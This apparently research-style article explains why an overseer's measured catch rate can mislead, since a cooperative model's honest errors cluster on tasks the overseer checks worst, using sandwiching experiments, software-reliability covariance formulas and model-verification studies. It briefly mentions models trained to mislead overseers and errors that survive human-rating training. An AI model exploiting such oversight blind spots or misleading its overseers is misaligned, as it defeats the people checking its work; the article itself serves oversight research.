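# Honest model errors that concentrate where checking is hardest

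## Catching a cooperative model's mistakes: the experiments and their simplifying assumption

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research on supervising AI systems when the supervisor knows less than the system or has too little time to check all its output. Experiments in the field often pair a cooperative model, meaning one that is trying to do the task, with a weaker overseer. The overseer, a person or another model, judges whether each output is correct, and researchers count how many of the model's mistakes it catches. This count is easy to misread because the model may make most of its mistakes on the tasks that its overseer is worst at checking. This can happen without deception, since a question that is obscure to one of them is often obscure to the other.

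### Supervising a system that knows more

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares two definitions of scalable oversight. Amodei and colleagues (2016) described it as making effective use of limited human oversight in training AI models, so the main constraint was the supervisor's time. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) emphasized knowledge instead, since they had in mind systems that might outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* uses the term for weaker AI systems that supervise stronger ones, so the supervisor need not be a person.

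Most proposals give the overseer some help. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and the overseer picks a winner. In critique, a model points out possible flaws in another model's work. Such critiques have helped people find flaws in summaries and code, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), though the critics sometimes invent problems. *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production, so the evidence about them comes largely from experiments.

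### Sandwiching

In those experiments, if nobody can tell whether the model's answer is right, nobody can tell whether the overseer judged it well. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a way round this problem. The motivating example was GPT-3, a language model that seemed to have learned more about illnesses and remedies than the people one might ask on Reddit or Facebook, but tended to imitate a random internet user instead of giving the best advice it could. Cotra suggested using two groups of people, one less capable than the model at the task and one more capable, and finding out how the less capable group could reproduce the more capable group's judgments. For instance, people who cannot code would try to get a model to write short functions as well as it does after training by software engineers. People who know English but barely any French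 would try the same with a translation model.

Cotra called this sandwiching. In the fuller version that Bowman and colleagues set out, it runs as follows:

1. Researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than a typical person and less capable than an expert.
2. Non-experts work with the model, using whatever oversight technique is under test, until they are convinced that it performs well. They get no help from the experts, and may not consult anything the experts have written.
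3. The experts grade the result, comparing it with what the model does under their own careful supervision.
4. The researchers revise the technique and start again. They are looking for one that would work the first time, with no expert to grade it.

During the second step, the non-experts are in roughly the position everyone would be in with a model that surpasses all human experts. They have a capable assistant they cannot fully trust and no sure way to check their own decisions. In the experiment, however, someone can mark their work afterwards.

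Researchers still use the design. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), the non-expert is a user who cannot fully specify or verify a piece of software, the model drafts the requirements document, and an expert evaluator provides the reference judgment. To test oversight of AI systems that do research, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) recommend tasks that are easy for an expert to supervise but hard for a non-expert, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*.

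Cotra's proposal was untested until Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic tried a simplified version in 2022. Participants could only talk to the model, not retrain it, and an existing answer key replaced the experts. The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter model, far behind current ones, but later work keeps returning to the experiment's design. One task used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark built largely from practice exams. Many of its questions require specialist knowledge. The other task used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about stories of about 5,000 words, and gave participants five minutes. Nobody can read the whole story in that time, so ordinary readers could serve as non-experts.

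Five participants worked on each task, answering 100 questions with the assistant and a separate 100 without it. They could question the assistant however they liked and restart the conversation when they suspected it of sticking to a false claim. After each answer, the interface showed them the correct one. This departed from the design, because a real overseer gets no such feedback. Bowman and colleagues also dropped one participant per task who did better alone than the model did, reasoning that such a person is no longer a non-expert.

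| Accuracy (%), from Bowman and colleagues | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

A person with the model beat the model alone by about ten points on both tasks. *Confirmation bias* (2025) presents this result alongside other studies of people working with AI in which the benefit depended heavily on the task. The section on human checkers discusses a later reanalysis of the experiment.

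Measuring how well people catch errors requires counting the errors, but Bowman and colleagues scored final answers. An accuracy of 75 percent does not measure how often the assistant was wrong during the conversation, how often the participant noticed, or how often a participant talked a correct assistant into a mistake. The last could have happened, since participants found the assistant too ready to go along with their misunderstandings.

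### The basic rates

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 10 wrong. An overseer reads all 100 answers and rejects 7 of the wrong ones and 9 of the 90 correct ones.

| | Overseer rejects | Overseer accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Correct answers | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

The *error rate* is the share of outputs that are wrong, here 10 percent. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer rejects, here 7 out of 10, or 70 percent. Some papers call this the true negative rate. The *miss rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer accepts, here 30 percent. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs that the overseer rejects, here 9 out of 90, or 10 percent. The three wrong answers that the overseer accepted are *escaped errors*.

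We need both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate to describe an overseer. An overseer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate but is useless. Overall accuracy can't replace these two rates. The overseer in the example judged 88 out of 100 answers correctly, while one who accepted everything without reading it would have judged 90 correctly.

Somebody who relies on the accepted answers will want yet another number, the share of them that are wrong. In the example it is 3 out of 84, or 3.6 percent. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which deals with selecting model answers for review before release, gives the conversion. The paper's name for the catch rate is error recall, and its name for the share of errors among the answers that nobody reviewed is residual risk. With rejection in place of selection for review, the formula is:

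residual risk = error rate × (1 − catch rate) / (1 − share rejected)

For the example this gives 0.10 × 0.30 / 0.84, or about 3.6 percent. If the model's error rate doubles to 20 percent, the residual risk rises to about 7.7 percent, even though the overseer's catch and false-alarm rates haven't changed. For this reason the paper advises against comparing gains in residual risk across sets of answers with different error rates.

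All ten mistakes in the example are meant to be *honest errors*. The model makes them while trying to do the task, and they are neither intended to mislead nor selected because they would pass review. With a real model, it is hard to verify that errors were not selected this way. Developers commonly train models on human ratings, as the developers of the 2022 assistant did, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that such training leaves behind the kinds of errors that people fail to spot. A model can make such errors without intending to deceive. A later section discusses how to distinguish them from honest errors that happen to fall where checking is hard.

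### The assumption

Suppose the same model is about to answer 1,000 new questions, and we want to predict how many errors the overseer will miss. The natural forecast is 30, which is 1,000 multiplied by the error rate of 10 percent and the miss rate of 30 percent. The same calculation is exact for the original 100 answers, because the miss rate was measured on the ten mistakes in them. It is also a fair forecast if the new questions are like the old ones. But often the miss rate comes from somewhere else, such as seeded errors, which an experimenter inserts deliberately so as to know where they are, another model's errors, or an average over many kinds of task. The forecast then relies on the simplifying assumption that where the model errs is unrelated to where the overseer is weak.

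The number of errors that escape an overseer can depend heavily on which fields they fall in, even if the overseer and the total number of errors stay the same. For example, an overseer might miss 1 error in 10 in arithmetic and 5 in 10 in law. An experimenter who tests it on equal numbers of seeded errors from the two fields will find an average miss rate of 30 percent. If a model then makes 100 errors, 50 in each field, about 30 will escape, as the average predicts. If 90 are in law and 10 in arithmetic, about 46 will escape. If 90 are in arithmetic and 10 in law, about 14 will escape.

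People seldom state the assumption. Bowman and colleagues did not need it because they reported accuracy and did not forecast escaped errors from separate averages. People usually introduce it later, when they multiply an error rate from one source by a miss rate from another. Ghanem (2026) does state it in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, when discussing software that one AI model builds and another tests. Ghanem argues that verification standards implicitly treat the chance that a flaw escapes as the average rate at which the builder produces flaws multiplied by the average rate at which the tester misses them. One such standard, IEEE 1012, defines independent verification by technical, managerial and financial separation from the developer. Ghanem objects that two organisations can meet all three criteria while licensing the same model and sharing its weaknesses. This claim is about software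 standards, not sandwiching experiments, but the multiplication is the same, and the next section derives the term it omits.

The notes that participants wrote for Bowman and colleagues contain hints that the assistant's errors and participants' checking were related, though in different ways on the two tasks. On the exam questions, participants came to trust the assistant's facts and distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. If the assistant really was weaker there, they were most watchful where it was most often wrong, which would raise the catch rate. On the reading task, errors may have been more common where checking was harder. Participants could check a factual claim by asking for a quotation and searching the story for it, but they found that the assistant invented more when a question was open to interpretation, and a quotation often can't settle such a question. Bowman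 and colleagues add that participants sometimes accepted false claims that sounded confident and plausible, because they knew little about the subject and had little means of checking. These are impressions from a handful of people, not measurements, but I think they are reason enough to test whether errors and checking are independent rather than assume it.

The assumption is still attractive because it allows a single number to summarise an overseer. A laboratory could measure a catch rate once, on whatever errors are easiest to produce, and then apply it to other tasks and models. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* takes a more elaborate approach to this kind of simplification. It gives each player in an oversight game an Elo score, the kind of rating chess players have, and models the chance of successful oversight from the capabilities of the two sides. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026),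 a framework for human oversight, successful error detection depends on both how detectable the errors are and how well the overseer can identify them. On that view, a catch rate describes an overseer's performance on a particular collection of errors and has to be measured again for a new collection.

### Why the baseline matters

Honest errors that reviewers miss can do harm by themselves. Bowkis and colleagues consider AI systems that do safety research without scheming, and argue that such errors could still add up to a convincing but badly wrong assessment that the next model is safe. In most fields later work would expose the mistakes, but here developers might deploy the model before that happens.

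The catch rate for honest errors also serves as a baseline for judging deception. Researchers measure how much harder a deceptive model is to oversee by comparing the same overseer's performance against that model and against a cooperative one. *evaluating oversight robustness with incentivized reward* makes this comparison by scoring simulated overseers against models trained with and without an incentive to mislead them.

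Such a comparison is only as good as its cooperative baseline. Suppose an overseer catches 70 percent of seeded errors, but only 50 percent of a cooperative model's own errors on the same tasks, because those fall mostly where the overseer is weak. If it catches 45 percent of a deceptive model's errors, deception accounts for 5 points of the 25-point drop from the seeded rate, and the location of the errors accounts for the other 20. Using seeded errors as the baseline would attribute all 25 points to deception. Similarly, a company that measured a 70 percent catch rate in testing and finds 50 percent in use may start to suspect its model of deceiving it, when the only change is that customers are asking more questions about law.

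## How task difficulty links the model's errors to the overseer's misses

An overseer's catch rate can fall because customers ask more questions about law, but it can also depend on which questions they ask within one field. Tasks differ in *difficulty*, meaning how likely a typical solver is to fail them. If the model and the overseer tend to fail on the same tasks, the model will make many of its errors where the overseer is least likely to catch them. The size of this effect follows from a short piece of algebra that reliability researchers worked out in the 1980s to predict how often two computer programs would fail on the same input.

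### From a single task to a pool of tasks

Let x be a task from a pool that contains tasks in the proportions in which they come up in use. Let e(x) be the chance that the model gets x wrong, and let m(x) be the chance that the overseer accepts the model's answer to x, given that the answer is wrong. Both are probabilities because a language model usually samples its output at random, so it can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, and because a human overseer's attention varies.

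An error escapes on task x if the model makes it and the overseer then misses it. The chance of this is e(x) × m(x). Averaging over the pool gives the escaped-error rate, the share of all outputs that are both wrong and accepted. We write this rate as E[em], where E is the average over tasks.

The simple forecast in the previous section multiplied two averages, E[e] and E[m]. But the average of a product usually differs from the product of the averages, and the difference is the covariance:

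Cov(e, m) = E[(e − E[e]) × (m − E[m])] = E[em] − E[e]E[m]

To compute it from the first expression, take each task and ask how far the model's error rate on it lies above the model's average, and how far the overseer's miss rate lies above the overseer's average. Multiply the two numbers, then average over tasks. The result is positive if the two rates tend to be high together and low together, and negative if one tends to be high where the other is low. Rearranging gives the escaped-error rate:

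E[em] = E[e]E[m] + Cov(e, m)

So the simple forecast is right if the covariance is zero. If the covariance is positive, more errors escape than the forecast predicts.

Dividing the escaped-error rate by the error rate gives the share of the model's errors that escape. One minus this share is the *target catch rate*, the catch rate over the errors the model makes in the use one cares about, in the proportions in which it makes them:

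target catch rate = 1 − E[em] / E[e]

The target catch rate weights tasks by how often the model fails on them. If q(x) is the share of the pool that x makes up, then x has weight q(x)e(x) / E[e], which is the share of the model's errors that fall on x. A task that the model never fails has no weight, however bad the overseer is at checking it. A task that the model fails half the time counts 25 times as much as an equally common one that it fails 1 time in 50. A plain average of m(x) over tasks instead gives the miss rate for a hypothetical model that errs equally often on every task.

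Combining the two formulas gives a third, which shows how far a plain average can mislead:

target catch rate = 1 − E[m] − Cov(e, m) / E[e]

In *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, Popov and Littlewood (2004) give the same expression for two programs, where the last two terms are the chance that the second program fails on an input on which the first has failed. Because the covariance is divided by the error rate, even a small covariance can matter a great deal for a model that seldom errs.

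### Easy, medium and hard tasks

Suppose a pool of 10,000 tasks is 60 percent easy, 30 percent medium and 10 percent hard. The model and the overseer both do worse as the tasks get harder.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 6,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Model's error rate | 2% | 10% | 50% | 9.2% |
| Overseer's miss rate | 10% | 30% | 70% | 22% (average over tasks) |
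| Errors | 120 | 300 | 500 | 920 |
| Escaped errors | 12 | 90 | 350 | 452 |

If errors and misses were independent, 2.0 percent of outputs would be escaped errors (the 9.2 percent error rate × the 22 percent average miss rate). The actual figure is 4.5 percent, and the covariance between errors and misses accounts for the other 2.5 points. The overseer catches 468 of the 920 errors, so the target catch rate is 51 percent. Subtracting the average miss rate from one would have given 78 percent. Hard tasks make up a tenth of the pool but account for 54 percent of the errors and 77 percent of the escaped errors.

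The target catch rate can also change when the overseer stays the same. Suppose a new model has error rates of 0.5, 4 and 40 percent on the three classes. These rates are all lower than before, and escaped errors fall from 4.5 to 3.2 percent of outputs. But an even larger share of the remaining errors are on hard tasks, so the target catch rate drops from 51 to 42 percent. A laboratory that tracked only the catch rate would conclude that its oversight had got worse. If the new model had instead halved the error rate in every class, the catch rate would have stayed at 51 percent.

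In this example, errors and misses can be independent on each task but not over the whole pool. Suppose every task has a wrong answer on file, and the overseer judges it whether or not the model gets the task right on a given attempt. On any one hard task, the overseer accepts the filed answer 70 percent of the time regardless of how the model did, so errors and misses are independent on that task. Over the whole pool, however, the overseer accepts the filed answer on 49 percent of the tasks the model got wrong and only 19 percent of the tasks it got right.

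The model's failure is evidence that the task is hard, and the overseer does badly on hard tasks. Their errors are therefore linked even though the model has not influenced the overseer. Keeping the two from communicating, or buying them from different companies, does not remove this dependence.

### Programs that fail together

The problem arose in software with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions on each input, and the majority output wins. Engineers had long used similar redundancy in hardware, where they could often assume that parts wear out independently, which let them multiply the failure probabilities. If the same held for programs, two versions that each fail on one in 1,000 inputs would fail together on only one in a million.

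Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why one should not expect this even of teams that never communicate. They imagined a population of programmers who might write the software, and defined θ(x) as the proportion of them whose programs fail on input x. Choose two programmers at random from a large population, each without regard to the other. On a given input x, both of their programs fail with probability θ(x)², so they are independent on each input. Averaging over inputs gives:

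E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The term (E[θ])² is what independence predicts. Var(θ), the variance of θ, measures how much the inputs differ in difficulty. Unless all inputs that come up are equally hard, the variance is positive, and an average pair of programs fails together more often than independence predicts. The variance is the covariance of θ with itself, so this is the escaped-error formula with e and m as the same function.

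Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the point with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. Someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, and neither affects the other, but both land tails with probability 0.26 rather than 0.25.

The gap here is tiny because the two conditions are nearly alike. It can be very large when failures are rare and a few inputs cause all of them. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a survey of this literature, gives a toy example with five inputs and four possible programs. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58 percent of the time. If failures were independent, two randomly chosen programs would fail together about 0.003 percent of the time, but they actually do so 0.37 percent of the time. When one program fails, the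 other also fails in nearly two cases out of three.

Programs can fail together far more often than they would if they failed independently, even when the failure rate is low on every input. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, every program handles 98.98 percent of inputs correctly, no input defeats more than 10 percent of programs, and the average failure rate is 2 in 10,000. On their figures, a second program still fails on about 3 percent of the inputs that defeat the first, nearly 150 times its usual rate. To get the voting system's failure rate below one in a billion, engineers who assumed independence would order five versions, but under the model they would need seventeen. Eckhardt and Lee made these distributions up because they had almost no data on how θ varies in practice, so the examples show what is possible but may not be typical.

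Their analysis of voting implies that adding more overseers of the same kind may not fix a weak one. If more than half the programs in the population fail on an input, a majority vote does worse on it than a single program, and adding versions makes the result worse still. The same can happen with three overseers that have the miss rates in the table above and judge each task independently. If an answer passes when at least two of them accept it, the miss rate falls from 10 to 2.8 percent on easy tasks and from 30 to 21.6 percent on medium ones, but rises from 70 to 78.4 percent on hard ones. Since most of the errors are on hard tasks, the escaped-error rate rises from 4.5 to 4.6 percent. A forecast based on the average miss rate of 22 percent would have been a fall from 2.0 to 1.1 percent.

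Letting any one of the three overseers block an answer works better, reducing escaped errors to 1.8 percent, but it also produces more false alarms. If the overseers' misses were independent, only 0.1 percent of errors would have escaped.

### Testing independence with a million inputs

John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California published the best-known test of independence in 1986. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, using fifteen conditions about the geometry of a set of points. A version entered the experiment only if it passed 200 test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program they presumed correct.

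If versions fail independently, their individual failure rates determine how many inputs should cause two or more to fail at once. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, far more inputs did so than chance could explain. Some proponents of N-version programming disputed the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* says that critics had described the work inaccurately. Knight and Leveson's hypothesis had concerned only the statistical independence of failures.

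Littlewood and colleagues report that the average three-version voting system in the experiment was ten times as reliable as the average single version. But reliability varied widely, and some three-version systems were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

Rejecting independence does not establish that variation in difficulty was the cause, because the programmers might simply have made the same mistakes. But Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that some programs with apparently different logical errors still failed together more often than chance would explain. These cases point towards difficulty, because they suggest that certain special inputs cause trouble in several parts of the solution. An overseer and a model could likewise go wrong together on such inputs without sharing a misconception.

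AI coding agents show a similar pattern. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with agents in place of the students. They used 69 combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 test cases. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times. If failures were independent, this would have happened about 115 times, and the excess is 29 standard deviations. Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three never failed.

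Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Difficulty and ambiguity are different causes, since an ambiguous instruction may be easy to carry out once interpreted, yet several agents may all choose the wrong interpretation. Both would appear as a high value of θ in Eckhardt and Lee's model, because θ measures how many programs fail on an input, whatever the reason.

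The cause matters for oversight. More time may help a checker with a hard calculation, but it will do little for one who misread the question the same way the model did.

These experiments show that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs. None included an overseer, so they show only that a positive covariance between errors and misses is plausible. Estimating how much m(x) rises with difficulty requires evidence from people and models that check answers, which the next section covers.

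### When the covariance is zero or negative

Eckhardt and Lee's formula cannot be applied directly to an overseer, because it gives both parties the same difficulty function. A model that writes an answer and a person who reads it are doing different jobs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, supplied the more general version. They considered teams that use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. An input that is hard for a team using method A may be easier for one using method B, so each method has its own function, θA and θB. The chance that two programs written by different methods both fail is:

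E[θA θB] = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

Replacing θA and θB with e and m gives the formula for the escaped-error rate. A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. In theory, then, programs written by different methods could fail together less often than independence predicts, and an overseer could catch more of a model's errors than the overseer's average miss rate would suggest.

For instance, an overseer might skim the easy answers and check the hard ones carefully, missing 25 percent of errors on easy tasks, 20 percent on medium ones and 10 percent on hard ones. Its average miss rate over the pool of 10,000 tasks is still 22 percent. But with the original model's error rates, only 1.4 percent of outputs are escaped errors, and the target catch rate is 85 percent. The earlier overseer's target catch rate was 51 percent, and the two rates differ only because the overseers miss errors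 at different levels of difficulty.

In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, participants answering exam questions may have checked the assistant's arithmetic more closely once they learned to distrust it. An overseer can only focus their checking this way if they know where the model is weak and can do something about it. Extra attention may not help much on a task the overseer doesn't understand.

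The covariance is zero if the overseer misses the same share of errors on every task, however the model's error rate varies. An overseer with a reliable answer key would come close to this, as would one that accepted answers at random. The covariance is also zero if the model errs equally often on every task, or if tasks where the two rates vary in the same direction happen to offset tasks where they vary in opposite directions.

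Littlewood and colleagues report in their survey that Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation between difficulty functions from two sets of data. It was positive in the data from the 1986 experiment and negative in data from an experiment with seeded errors, which the survey describes as a rather contrived case. Littlewood and colleagues advise engineers to measure the dependence between versions and not assume a value for it. They see no current way to justify assuming a negative correlation for real systems.

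Sorting tasks into classes only partly helps with the measurement. Littlewood and colleagues show that the covariance has two parts, one that reflects differences between classes and one that is the average covariance among tasks within a class. The table of easy, medium and hard tasks leaves out the second part because it treats all hard tasks as alike.

Suppose instead that half of the hard tasks have an error rate of 30 percent and a miss rate of 50 percent, and the other half have rates of 70 and 90 percent. The averages for the class are still 50 and 70 percent, but the escaped-error rate for the whole pool rises from 4.5 to 4.9 percent, and the target catch rate falls from 51 to 47 percent. If errors and misses rise together within classes as well as between them, multiplying each class's average rates still underestimates how many errors escape.

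Knowing how difficulty varies for only one of the two parties is sometimes enough to put an upper limit on the probability that both fail. *Impact of difficulty variation on coincident failure probability* does this for a system that pairs software with hardware. The section on estimation returns to such bounds.

### A checker sees the answer

The analogy with redundant software is imperfect. In N-version programming, the second program receives the same input as the first but never sees the first one's output. An overseer has to judge the model's output, so its chance of missing an error depends on which wrong answer the model gave and how the model presented it, as well as on the task.

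Suppose that when a model fails a certain task, it gives wrong answer A nine times in ten and wrong answer B one time in ten. Answer A is a natural misreading of the question, and the overseer misses it 80 percent of the time. Answer B is absurd, and the overseer misses it only 10 percent of the time. The overseer therefore misses 73 percent of the model's own errors on this task. An experimenter who planted A and B equally often would measure a miss rate of 45 percent on the same task, at the same difficulty, because the mix of errors would be different.

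The formula for the escaped-error rate is exact if m(x) comes from the model's own errors on x, and it then needs no assumption of independence on each task. If m(x) comes from seeded errors or another model's errors, the formula holds only if the overseer misses those errors as often as it would miss the model's own on the same task. That condition held by construction in the example of the answers on file, but in a real experiment it is a further assumption, and sorting the tasks by difficulty, however finely, does not make it true.

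Programs can also fail to be independent on each input. Popov and Littlewood note that some kinds of testing, such as running two versions against each other and fixing the problems found, can make each version more reliable but also make their failures more alike. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, extend the models to development processes that are not independent of each other. In these cases the dependence arises while people are building or testing the programs. With an overseer, it can arise during the judgment, because the overseer relies partly on the answer being judged.

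An overseer who works out an answer alone and then compares it with the model's is closer to a second program. But Eckhardt and Lee count two programs as failing together whenever both are wrong, even if their outputs differ. An overseer whose own wrong answer differs from the model's would notice the difference and could reject the model's answer, so an error escapes only when both arrive at the same wrong answer.

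For example, an overseer who gets a four-option question wrong 70 percent of the time, with errors spread evenly across the three wrong options, would match a particular wrong answer from the model only about 23 percent of the time. If both strongly tend to choose the same wrong option, the figure could be close to 70 percent. Comparing answers would also lead this overseer to reject the model's correct answers 70 percent of the time.

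Most overseers work from the model's answer, which can help or mislead them. A fluent explanation may persuade a reader who would have reached a different conclusion alone. But a reader can often check a quotation or a sum without being able to solve the whole problem. If a model fails a hard physics question because it multiplied two numbers incorrectly, someone who has a calculator but knows no physics may catch the error, so m(x) will be low on a task where e(x) is high.

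## Hard to solve, hard to check and hard to catch are different things

The tables in the previous section assumed that the overseer's miss rate climbs from 10 percent on easy tasks to 70 percent on hard ones. This sounds plausible, since someone who could not have solved a problem seems badly placed to judge a solution, but some hard problems have answers that anyone can check. When researchers measured catch rates at different levels of difficulty in 2025, most of the model overseers they tested showed no consistent decline on harder problems. Even so, most of the errors such an overseer misses can be on hard tasks.

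### Difficulty, checkability and subtlety

Task difficulty depends on who tries to solve the task, while checkability depends on who judges the result and with what time and tools. Factoring can be hard even when checking the factors is easy. Working by hand, most people would need a while to find that 8,051 is 83 × 97, but they could confirm it in half a minute. No known method lets an ordinary computer find the factors of a product of two 300-digit primes in a reasonable time, but such a computer can multiply the two primes in an instant. An overseer with a computer therefore has a miss rate near zero on such tasks, however often the model fails.

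*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains the difference between solving and checking in terms of search. Checking means testing one candidate, while solving means finding a candidate that passes. Anyone who can check can in principle solve by trying every candidate in turn, so the extra work in solving is the search. Whether there is always a way to avoid that search is the P versus NP question, an open problem in computer science.

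Formal proofs are also hard to find and easy to check. Mathematicians write them in a language such as Lean, and a program verifies every step. But the program cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a swarm of AI agents where 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition, without a real proof.

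A long proof in ordinary mathematical prose is usually hard both to find and to check. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes two features that formal proofs have and most others lack. Each step has one precise meaning, and the argument divides into self-contained parts that a reader can check one at a time. Without that division, the reader has to keep the whole argument in mind. The paper cites Gemini Deep Think, a Google system that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad but was only 50 percent accurate at grading olympiad proofs. *The Future of Facts* (2026) also notes earlier work in which models were better at producing outputs than at checking them.

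Some tasks have no clear test of whether an answer is right. Suppose a new training method halves the rate at which a chatbot gives dangerous advice in an experiment, and a model concludes that the method made the chatbot safer. That conclusion is easy to write, but checking it may require knowing whether the chatbot merely learned to avoid the kind of question in the test. Two experts might still disagree after reading all the evidence, so an overseer can judge the answer's quality only approximately. The task's difficulty is also hard to measure, because nobody can count how many solvers fail without knowing which answers are wrong.

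How hard an error is to catch also depends on the particular error. An error is *subtle* if an overseer can easily take it for a correct output. In the previous section, answers A and B to the same question were both wrong, but the overseer missed A eight times as often as B. For this reason, *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) treats the rate of wrong acceptance as a property of the individual case rather than a constant of the overseer.

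An error can be hard to catch even if the task is easy to solve and easy to check. Suppose a model gives 17 × 24 as 418 instead of 408. An overseer who looks at that calculation alone will almost certainly catch the slip, but in the middle of a forty-page report it may go unnoticed through several readings because nobody redoes the arithmetic.

One wrong intermediate claim can make a proof fail even when every later step follows validly from the ones before it. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) observes that such an error can be completely invisible on the surface. Locating the error is often the hard part. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) cites evidence that language models often manage to fix a faulty step they could not find themselves, provided someone points it out to them.

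### Fifteen models checking one another

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured how checking varies with difficulty. They had 14 open models (2 to 72 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-4o each solve problems and check all 15 models' solutions. The problems came from 12 benchmarks: 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 reasoning questions in ordinary language. All the problems have known answers, which the checking model did not see. It read the problem and one solution, wrote out its reasoning, and judged the solution correct or incorrect.

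Each of the 15 models attempted each problem 64 times. Zhou and colleagues defined a problem's difficulty by its average pass rate, the share of attempts that reached the right answer, and sorted the problems into four equal groups from hardest to easiest. For the checking, they drew eight of each model's 64 solutions to a problem, four right and four wrong if the model had produced enough of each.

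The overseers accepted fewer correct answers as the problems got harder, so the false-alarm rate rose steadily. The catch rate showed no clear trend. Both patterns held in all three fields and across model families. Zhou and colleagues found the same patterns when they estimated difficulty without an answer key, from how much one small model's answers varied between attempts.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the false alarms to overseers' tendency to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On a hard problem the overseer's own answer is often wrong, so it rejects a correct solution that doesn't match. For example, when GPT-4o checked a correct solution to a probability puzzle about two bags of coloured balls, it worked out an answer of 1/5 and rejected the right answer, 1/3. The researchers then had another model look for such mistakes in a large sample of GPT-4o's verdicts, and found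 them in 39.1 percent of its false alarms on hard problems.

The same habit may help explain why the catch rate holds up, since two different wrong answers also disagree. In open-ended mathematics, where there are many possible wrong answers, an overseer that couldn't solve any of the problems might reject nearly every answer. Its catch rate would then be close to 100 percent, even though it hadn't found any mistakes.

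With only a few options to choose from, comparing answers can be worse than guessing. Zhou and colleagues consider a question with three options on which the overseer always picks a wrong one. It rejects every correct answer from the model and accepts half of the wrong ones, because its choice matches the model's half the time. *Balanced accuracy*, the average of the catch rate and the share of correct answers accepted, is then 25 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. They give this as the reason overseers scored below chance on hard reasoning questions.

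Zhou and colleagues found an exception to the flat catch rate in two overseers that reason at length before giving a verdict, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in their "thinking" modes. In all three fields, both missed a larger share of errors on harder problems, as the previous section's tables assumed. Two models from one family are limited evidence, but many current models also reason at length, so this exception may be a better guide to present overseers than the main result.

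### Stronger models make subtler errors

The catch rate depended much more on which model made the error. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68 percent of the errors made by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17 percent of those made by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly every overseer showed a similar decline, including the two that reasoned at length.

Harder problems cannot explain the decline. Zhou and colleagues made this comparison only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once, and used one wrong solution per problem from each model at a time. The problems were therefore the same for every model, and only the errors differed.

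The weaker models often contradicted themselves, made basic arithmetic errors or stopped without giving an answer. Stronger models tended to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. When Zhou and colleagues had a model search wrong solutions for surface errors, the share containing one fell as the solver's ability rose. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes the same problem in current research mathematics, where language models rarely make surface mistakes, so a paper can read well and still contain a fundamental flaw that takes an expert a long time to find.

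The drop from 68 to 17 percent may overstate the effect somewhat. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer and may share blind spots. Mistakes in the answer keys would also distort the figures most for strong models, because a correct solution that is marked wrong would look like an extremely subtle error. But the pattern also appears in programming. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that stronger models' wrong programs pass verification more often on three benchmarks, replicating a 2024 result by Stroebl and colleagues.

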